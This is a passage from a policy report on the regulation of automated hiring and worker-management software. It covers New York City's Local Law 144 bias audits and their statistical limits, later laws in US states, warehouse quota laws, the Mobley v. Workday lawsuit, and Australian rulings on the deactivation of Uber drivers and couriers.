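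The department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might look into some. These refusals weaken its first argument, because under a law that lets employers exempt themselves, evidence of widespread non-compliance will not appear unless somebody looks for it. The argument about resources is stronger, since checking how thousands of employers use their software would take many more inspectors than reading 32 web pages.

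DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement to follow, as did Timko and Schmidt. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and DCI, which published Timko and Schmidt's article, sells help with these audits, so both firms benefit if employers take the threat of enforcement seriously.

### New leadership, but no known fine

Sam Levine took over the department in early 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. He had previously run the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, as law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) notes. The mayor has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). This weakens the argument that the department lacks resources. The department has also won large cases, most notably $131.5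 million from DoorDash for delivery workers in September.

In the autumn Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But the priorities WilmerHale lists for the department mostly concern consumers, such as personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The two proposed rules it mentions cover hidden fees and customer-service chatbots.

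No fine or named investigation under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, almost three and a half years after the law took effect. The 2023 rules also appear unchanged. The department may be working on cases that aren't public, since it can begin with a private request for information. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

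The department could start with the 17 potential violations from the state's audit, since it already knows the companies and their published reports. To reach employers that have published nothing, it would have to look for violations before anyone complains, which it declined to do in 2025.

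## What do New York's published bias audits reveal?

Few employers have published a bias audit under Local Law 144, but those published often show at least one racial group faring much worse than the most successful one. The audits are less useful for judging a particular employer, because an audit can combine data from many companies and jobs, and its ratios leave out every applicant whose race or sex is unknown. A few audits did not use data from real applicants.

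### How an audit turns applicants into ratios

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and screening software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues use this example in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study of the published audits. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If the software had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which suggests adverse impact.

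For tools that give scores, the ratio compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scored above the median. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women scored above it, the women's ratio would be 45 divided by 55, or 0.82.

Small numbers can make the four-fifths rule misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows federal guidance and also tests whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. If the software had advanced 38 women, the ratio would be 0.76, but the difference would not be significant. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, the difference would be significant. New York's rules require the ratios but not the significance test.

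The law also sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one with a ratio of 1. The city's consumer and worker protection department uses its complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, to invite reports of a missing audit, summary or notice, but not reports of a bad result.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no register. Some employers and auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it.

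Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose New York branch had called for a stronger law, but the team published its data and code for others to check. There appears to be no newer count. *Applied and Filtered*, an August 2026 study of Barcelona's public employment agency, still relies on the 116 audits.

| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
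| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date given for the tool's first use | 86% |
| No job or position identified | 62% |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

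The 53% is less alarming than it looks because a full audit contains 23 ratios, with two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* counted 386 ratios in the 13 distinct reports it collected, and 96% of them were above 0.8. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about six in ten full audits would contain at least one such ratio.

Small groups make such results more likely. In an example audit in *The Rules of the City of New York*, the software advances 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A single low ratio is a good reason to look at the tool more closely, but it does not show that the tool is biased.

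Other choices can make a tool look better than it is. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often did so for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Some also compared every group with one that did not have the highest rate, which explains the ratios above 1. If a tool advances 40% of Black applicants, 50% of white applicants and 60% of a very small group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67 under the rules but 0.8 if the auditor compares them with white applicants.

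The researchers also looked for renewals, since the law requires an audit every year. They found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers and vendors may have let their audits lapse, but some may have stopped using the tool or moved the report.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and in several audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. An auditor must publish the number of these applicants but does not have to say how the tool treated them.

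Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change a group's selection rate. Suppose *a* known members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If those *x* applicants all belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be between *s* / (*a* + *x*), if the tool rejected them all, and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*), if it selected them all.

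In the earlier example, the software advanced 40 of 100 women and 50% of men. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, the published ratio would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would depend on who those 50 were.

| How many of the 50 are women | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| All 50 | 0.53 | 1.20 |

In the last row, the lowest rate is 40 out of 150, or 26.7%, and dividing it by 50% gives 0.53. The highest is 90 out of 150, or 60%, which gives 1.2. The same published figure is therefore consistent with either a serious disadvantage for women or a small advantage.

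When the researchers applied the method of the last row to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They present the ranges as a demonstration and acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants have the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. They doubted that milder assumption too, because research on demographic data suggests that it seldom holds.

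Even 28% probably overstates the problem, because it includes ratios that were already below 0.8, and the lowest figure for each group is calculated as if the tool rejected every unknown member. But the effect can be large enough to matter. In the city's model audit, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, and the auditor leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If these people had the same racial mix as the other applicants, the ratio could be as low as 0.77.

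Auditors could narrow these ranges without asking applicants anything, because the software has a result for each of them. If an auditor reported that the tool had advanced 30 of the 50 unknown applicants, the tool could have rejected at most 20 uncounted women, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.53 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for the unknown group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures that use only data an organisation already holds. It also credits New York for requiring auditors to state the number of unknown applicants and the source of the data.

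### Whose applicants the numbers describe

Three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data, meaning records of how the tool had treated real applicants, but auditors are allowed to pool these records from many employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, and the rules set no minimum contribution. The pooled records do not have to concern the same type of job, according to *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Readers of a published audit often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

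Pooling can hide bias because one job can offset another. Imagine a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

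In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports that Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, said they found roughly this pattern. The study covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all using software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the software recommended or rejected them based on how they played. Across all the jobs, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

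Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position with enough data. About 11% of these positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%. Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of these differences again.

The data end in December 2022, before New York's law took effect, so the study does not test any published audit. It covers one vendor's games, which may behave differently from software that reads CVs, and only 40% of applicants had stated their race. It is still strong evidence against pooling, because it applies much the same calculation as New York's rules to real hiring decisions, and the result changes with the level of detail. The researchers recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

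Employers can also set different cut-offs for the same tool. NYCLU gives the example of one employer that interviews anyone who scores over five and another that considers only applicants who score nine or more. An audit that pools their data may not accurately describe either employer.

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that several employers had posted some identical results, which the researchers call "silent duplicates". Reports from the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the clothing retailer Burlington probably included results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules on pooling may allow this, but the reports did not make the duplication clear. All the duplicates came from audits by DCI Consulting Group.

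Another 16% of reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. The department lets the auditor decide what counts as significant, according to Crowell & Moring. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. About half of every group then scores above the median, so the ratios come out close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

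### What the median leaves out

For tools that give scores, the rules assume in effect that half of all applicants succeed, but few employers interview that many. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Local Law 144* with two imaginary groups that have the same median score of 50 but standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 5 and 15. Half of each group scores above 50, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it will interview about 16% of the second group and 0.1% of the first.

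They also tested real data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. Checking each model for sex and for ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the median and the real cut-off gave the same answer on the four-fifths rule. In three of the other four, using the median missed bias that the real cut-off showed. This company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, and the two results could differ more for an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

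Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which produced about a fifth of the reports in the later count of published audits. They suggest averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, which would suit a vendor whose customers use different cut-offs. The simplest solution for an employer with a fixed cut-off would be to test that one.

BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) illustrates the problem. It covers Gem's recruiting software, which ranks candidates using criteria weighted by the user. The auditor used the median to calculate scoring rates, as the rules require, but a recruiter who reads only the first page of a long list sees only candidates ranked above the median.

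### What auditors think of the test

Some people who carry out these audits think that impact ratios cannot show whether a tool is fair. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls the ratio "limited and misleading" as a measure of fairness, but accepts the city's reason for choosing it. The ratio can be calculated without knowing how well applicants would have done the job, which employers rarely know about those they rejected. But without that information, an audit cannot show that a tool works, since software that picked applicants at random would have ratios near 1.

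*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. In addition to the ratios, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by researchers who have done audits under the law, requires a review of the company's governance and its assessment of risks. They consider these necessary to calculate the ratios rigorously.

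This freedom also lets auditors declare that a tool has "passed", although the law has no such category. BABL AI passed a tool from the vendor Eightfold in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit in which a tool had failed. Clients can decline to publish bad results, so this does not show that the auditor is lenient.

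An audit of one tool also reveals little about the rest of the hiring process. At the Barcelona agency, women were 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, which was not a significant difference. But *Applied and Filtered* found an impact ratio of 0.76 at the shortlisting stage for full-time jobs, and pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. It argues that an audit like New York's would have found the system non-discriminatory. This is slightly overstated, because a New York audit doesn't rule on whether a system discriminates, and it would examine the stage at which the software is used. Still, its ratios would not have shown the differences between full-time and other jobs.

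### What readers can do with an audit

Job applicants learn from an audit that a tool exists and how groups fared on average. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for applicants, explains that a ratio below 0.8 indicates potential bias. But applicants usually cannot find out which cut-off the employer used or whether the figures include the job they applied for.

The department can use the documents to find formal breaches, such as a missing date of first use, a ratio above 1 or a report more than a year old, without visiting the employer. However, the state's auditors found that it had overlooked many problems in the reports it checked. An agency would need results for each job at the employer's real cut-off to find discrimination. The city's Commission on Human Rights, not the department, enforces the laws against discrimination.

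The audits are also weak evidence in court. American discrimination law assesses adverse impact one position at a time, so neither a pooled ratio of 0.7 nor one of 0.95 establishes whether a particular employer's use of the tool had an adverse impact. Dunham reports that Bana warned employers that they, rather than the vendor, bear most of the legal risk. Even a low ratio for the job in question would not settle a case. Bommasani and colleagues note that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not necessarily make the employer's conduct illegal.

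An audit may help a claimant more by revealing that records exist. To calculate the ratios from historical data, someone had to match applicants' race and sex with the software's decisions. A claimant could ask the court to order the company to hand over those records, and an expert could then calculate the ratio for the job in question.

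## Did later American laws fix the weaknesses of New York's?

New York's law lets employers decide whether their hiring software is covered, depends on complaints that few applicants could make, and sets no minimum result for an audit. Later American laws fix some of these weaknesses. Colorado's law covers much more software, and California will sometimes make the employer prove that it did not rely on a program. But none of the laws in the table below requires a published bias audit, and most have not taken effect. Only warehouse quota laws and lawsuits under older discrimination law have a longer record.

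| Law | Start | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's civil-rights rules | October 2025 | Do not discriminate through automated systems, and keep records | Civil Rights Department; the individual, in court |
| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Do not use AI with a discriminatory effect, and tell people about its use | State civil-rights agency; the individual, in court |
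| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Give notice, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review | Attorney general only |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | Give notice, and offer an opt-out or an appeal | Privacy agency |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | July 2027 | Have a person check decisions to discipline or dismiss | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
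| Connecticut's SB 5 | October 2027 | Give applicants and employees notice | Civil-rights commission and courts, for discrimination |

### Illinois and Connecticut chose notices over audits

Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI applies even if the employer did not mean to discriminate. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law covers most employers with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks a year.

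The state's draft rules would require a notice whenever AI influences or facilitates an employment decision. Employers would have to name the tool and its vendor, the decisions it affects and the kinds of personal data it processes. Employees would get the notice every year and within 30 days of a new system being introduced, and applicants would find it in the job advertisement. The rules would cover a recruiter who reads every CV and gives the software's ranking less weight than experience, a use for which New York's law requires no audit. But Cunningham and Witt report that the state has postponed the rules, so employers must notify people without knowing what a sufficient notice contains.

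Unlike New Yorkers, people in Illinois can take their own complaint to the state's civil-rights agency and then to court. But evidence is hard for them to get, because Illinois prohibits discriminatory results without making employers publish selection rates. New York requires employers to publish those rates but does not punish them for bad ones.

Connecticut's notices must include the tool's trade name, its purpose, its data sources and how it assesses the data. An employer can skip the notice if a reasonable person would find it obvious that they were dealing with such a tool. As in New York, the employer will usually judge for itself whether the tool played a large enough part in the decision for the law to apply.

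### Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect

The most ambitious of these laws, the Colorado AI Act, passed in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems every year. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged it, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, called the original "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

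Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Its definitions are still broader than New York's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software if its output is more than a minimal factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. A ranking that counts for 30% of a recruiter's judgement would therefore probably be covered in Denver, though not in Manhattan.

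An employer in Denver must tell applicants beforehand, at least through a prominent public notice, that it uses software to help make hiring decisions. If the software helps to reject an applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for the name of the tool and the types and sources of data it used, correct factual errors, and request a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. This standard is much stricter than the human checks that platforms described to European regulators.

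However, the employer owes a rejected applicant a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects thousands of applicants a month could argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable. The applicant also cannot use the right of correction to challenge her score, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from that right.

The law excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially affect something like pay or selection. It covers only work that creates or may create an employment relationship, so an app driver classed as self-employed would first have to dispute that status. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises the law for exempting many industries that are likely to use these systems.

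Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The office must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). An employer could therefore wait for a warning before writing its notices, much as Italian platforms may be able to wait for an inspection.

In October the attorney general's office published draft rules and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that this statement does not bind later enforcement and that the office had not estimated what compliance would cost. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the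 final rules, or for staged deadlines. Its complaint about timing is reasonable, since the final rules will appear only shortly before the law takes effect on 1 January. Because enforcement will start leniently, a lack of cases in 2027 will be weak evidence that employers are complying.

### California's two sets of rules on hiring software

California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. An employer remains responsible for a discriminatory decision even if software made or heavily influenced it, as PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) explains. Employers must keep the systems' data for four years, so the records are more likely to still exist if a rejected applicant sues. A court can also consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers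 a reason to test, although the rules don't make them publish the results.

California's privacy agency wrote the other set of rules, which takes effect on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these rules with Colorado's law. California's privacy rules cover only businesses above certain sizes, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, while Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes non-profits. California's rules also cover software only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

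California's privacy rules would not cover the software if a recruiter reads every CV alongside the ranking. If she opens only the top 30 of 300, the other 270 applicants have a good argument that no person was involved in their rejection. Where the rules apply, applicants can learn how the software processed their data and what output it produced about them. They can generally also opt out or appeal to a person, unless the employer uses the tool only to assess how well applicants could do the job and it works without unlawful discrimination. Many hiring tools are marketed as meeting both conditions.

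### What changed between the vetoed and signed Robo Bosses bills

California's unions wanted a law covering workers after they are hired. Legislators passed SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He accepted that automated systems could harm workers but criticised "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools. He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as these systems' main input, because he thought it could remove a way to reward good employees.

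The sponsors left the provisions Newsom had criticised out of the new bill, SB 947. It did not require employers to give notice before using a system or to notify job applicants, and it did not limit the use of customer ratings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis from June. An early version let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that right, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They narrowed the bill again over the summer, before Newsom signed it on 30 September.

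| | Version of June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need a human check | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| What the reviewer must do | Carry out an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, possibly with the software's own data |
| What a worker can request | A copy of 12 months of data, the software's output and the vendor's name | A description of the data |
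| Predicting behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned where the employer predicts and punishes the use of legal rights |

Most drivers and couriers lost their protection when the text stopped covering contractors and deactivation. Uber and Lyft had opposed the June version, but that does not prove they secured the change.

California's SB 947, as signed, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). No other American state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use any output that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must get a plain-language notice with contact details for someone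 who can explain more.

The review may take little work. Suppose software flags a warehouse employee as 30% slower than her colleagues. A supervisor could check the same scanner records, confirm the calculation and approve her dismissal. The records might not show that her scanner was faulty or that she had the heaviest items. The law lets the supervisor interview witnesses or read her personnel file but does not require it. An independent investigation, as in the June version, would be more likely to find the cause.

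The rule on evidence is stronger. Once someone has shown that an automated system was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law, whereas in New York an outsider has to find out how a recruiter used a ranking. But the employer has to send notice only if it relied primarily on the system, so one that believes its supervisors make the decisions will send none. A dismissed employee then has to learn about the software some other way before the rule on evidence can help her.

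California's penalty is $500 per violation, the same as in the vetoed bill. An employer that dismissed 100 people by software alone would owe $50,000 if the state counted one violation for each. Colorado's maximum for 100 violations would be $2 million. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also ask a court for punitive damages, so a serious case could cost more. Employees cannot sue for damages under the act, but a separate statute lets them seek some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, and courts may have to decide whether that statute covers violations of this act.

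A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management. This resembles the European preference for negotiated rules, but few American private-sector workers have a union.

### Employers' objections

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version of the bill, arguing that it regulated low-risk tools, burdened the smallest employers and would turn any misstep into costly litigation. It also warned that the bill would discourage the development of software that could reduce bias. The coalition said it understood concerns about people losing their jobs solely because of automated tools, but thought the bill was not tailored to those concerns.

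The signed law addresses part of this, because it now focuses on discipline and dismissal. The Chamber still opposed it because of compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A basic check should cost little for an employer whose managers already review dismissals. Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers, let it decide without human input. The outright ban may therefore affect far fewer employers than the rule on relying "primarily" on software.

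Newsom signed three other workplace bills the same day, which restrict software that infers employees' emotions, ban most surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and require employers to say in mass-layoff notices if AI substantially caused the job losses. He vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members (Merchant 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). California's unions therefore did not get the advance information that Spanish works councils have had since 2021.

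### Warehouse quotas: a law with a record

California had already regulated one kind of algorithmic management, the speed targets that software sets and tracks in warehouses. Since 2022, large warehouse employers there have had to give each employee a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent employees from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law. Employees who think a quota does this can request 90 days of their own speed records. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, even if no one has complained.

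In the best-known case, California's Labor Commissioner announced in June 2024 that it had cited Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The penalty was $100 per violation, and the total was large only because so many employees had not received a written description of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and assessed employees against their colleagues' performance over time. The commissioner considered this exactly the kind of system the law was meant to cover.

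Amazon appealed, so the state had not collected the $5.9 million it claimed. The case concerned missing documents and did not establish that the pace of work was unlawful. That would require evidence that a particular target kept people from taking breaks or working safely. A written target is still useful to employees because they can compare it with their own records.

Injury data explain why legislators cared about work speed, but they don't show whether the laws reduced it. A US Senate committee's staff reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that the company's own researchers had linked speed to injuries. Amazon disputed the report. To test the quota laws, researchers would have to compare injuries and work speeds before and after the laws took effect, preferably using warehouses in states without such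 laws as a comparison group.

The No Robo Bosses Act leaves the quota law in place. An employer that complies with the new act's notice rules may skip similar notices required by other state laws, but this exemption does not cover quotas.

### What discrimination lawsuits can uncover

Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley's lawsuit over his rejected job applications, is legally novel mainly because it targets the software vendor. Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent when its software screened out applicants. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was also an employment agency, and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. That left mainly a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others.

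This theory avoids one of the main problems with New York's Local Law 144, which makes each employer responsible although the vendor usually holds the data. If Workday is liable as an agent, one lawsuit can reach a system used by thousands of employers. In the nationwide age claim, Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period.

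The case has also produced information that no American disclosure law requires. In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that had used the AI features of HiredScore, a screening product Workday had bought the year before. The list went to Mobley's lawyers, who needed it to find people who could join the case, and was not made public. New York City has never had a list of the employers using a covered tool, even a private one. If the case reaches a trial, experts may be able to test how the software treated older applicants, which the city's bias audits do not cover.

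Almost four years after he sued, Mobley has won procedural rulings only, and the court could still split up the nationwide group.

An agency can act faster when the evidence is simple. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, in 2022, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed this after applying twice with the same details but different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, or at most about $1,800 each on average. A fixed age limit is much easier to prove than bias in a ranking that combines hundreds of features.

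### Federal pressure on state laws

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules as low a priority as possible, and the EEOC told its staff to close disparate-impact complaints by the end of that September. The order did not repeal the statutes, so Mobley could continue. But applicants now depend more on private lawyers, and New York City can expect fewer leads from federal cases, a source the state's auditors had suggested it use. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects is state law, so the federal change does not directly weaken it.

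The administration has also tried to limit the state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. EPIC notes that Polis had publicly supported the moratorium, although Colorado had the most ambitious law. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", two months after the state had repealed it.

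This pressure is hard to separate from companies' lobbying within the states. Colorado had already postponed its act before the court blocked it, and the act's sponsor came to think that it went too far. xAI's lawsuit was still pending when Polis signed the replacement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new law as well. The new law's requirements for notices and human review should be harder to attack as ideological than a duty to prevent discrimination, so the weaker law may be more likely to survive.

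## What have rules outside Europe and the United States produced?

Australia has a law written for drivers and couriers, most of whom California's No Robo Bosses Act left out. Since February 2025 they have been able to challenge the deactivation of their accounts before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, which has ordered Uber to reopen accounts and repay lost earnings. China has issued many more rules on delivery algorithms, but most of what is known about their effects comes from regulators and the platforms. The Indian state of Karnataka has set up a board and a welfare fee, but it is not yet clear what its rules on automated systems can do.

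### The Australian test for an unfair deactivation

The Australian law avoids the question of whether platform workers are employees by protecting "employee-like" workers. This category covers contractors who work through a platform and meet at least two of three conditions: little bargaining power, little authority over how they do the work, and earnings no higher than those of an employee doing comparable work.

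Australia's Fair Work Commission set out the rules for unfair deactivation claims in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), its first ruling on such a claim after a full hearing. A claimant must have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months and must apply within 21 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The tribunal then checks whether the platform complied with the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which requires a preliminary notice, a chance to reply and a final decision. If the platform complied, the claim fails. Otherwise, the tribunal considers whether the platform had a valid reason related to the worker's capacity or conduct, which steps of the Code it followed, and anything else the tribunal finds relevant.

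Deactivation for serious misconduct never counts as unfair. A platform may also suspend a worker for up to seven business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, fraud or a danger to passengers.

If a worker wins, the tribunal can order the platform to restore the account and pay lost earnings, but it must consider what the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. It may not award any other compensation. Apart from legal fees, losing therefore costs a platform little more than it would have paid the worker anyway.

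In March 2025 a passenger accused Mohammad Hotak, an Uber driver in Adelaide, of making threats with a baseball bat. Hotak denied having a weapon, said the passengers had assaulted him after he asked them to stop using drugs in his car, and reported the incident to the police. Uber deactivated him on 8 April and reopened his account on 19 May, just before it had to answer his claim. It conceded that it could not prove it had followed the Code, but argued that the tribunal had nothing left to remedy.

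The Transport Workers' Union (TWU), which represented Hotak, replied that Uber's argument would let a platform shut someone out for months, reopen the account just before a ruling and owe nothing. The tribunal rejected the argument, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, and told the two sides to work out how much pay Hotak had lost.

### How Umair Ayyub got his account back

The most important ruling on software ordered Uber Eats to reinstate Umair Ayyub, a Canberra courier, after an automated dismissal. He had made more than 5,856 deliveries for Uber Eats, following more than 18,000 trips as an Uber driver. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes the case in detail.

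In late 2024 Uber Eats introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85%, but it did not tell Ayyub, a courier, until 21 February 2025. Customers and restaurants could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and they rated only 7.2% of deliveries. Uber calculated a running score from the date it notified the courier, and separately required 85% over the last ten rated trips, which meant at least nine good ratings. At the usual rate, ten ratings would take about 140 deliveries, so two thumbs down in that time could put a courier below the ten-trip requirement. Uber never disclosed this method to couriers.

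The software sent Ayyub warnings and then a preliminary deactivation notice, all without human involvement. Twenty of his last 100 ratings had been negative, nine of them without explanation. In another negative rating, a restaurant had complained that he had no delivery bag, although he testified that he always used one and Uber did not challenge this.

Ayyub replied to the notice by describing Canberra's parking and traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. A review team in the Philippines or India assessed his reply but could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations. After his final warning his ratings rose to 85.7%, the score that six good ratings out of seven would give, but older ratings kept his running score too low. On 3 June Uber decided to deactivate him, and it told him on 8 July.

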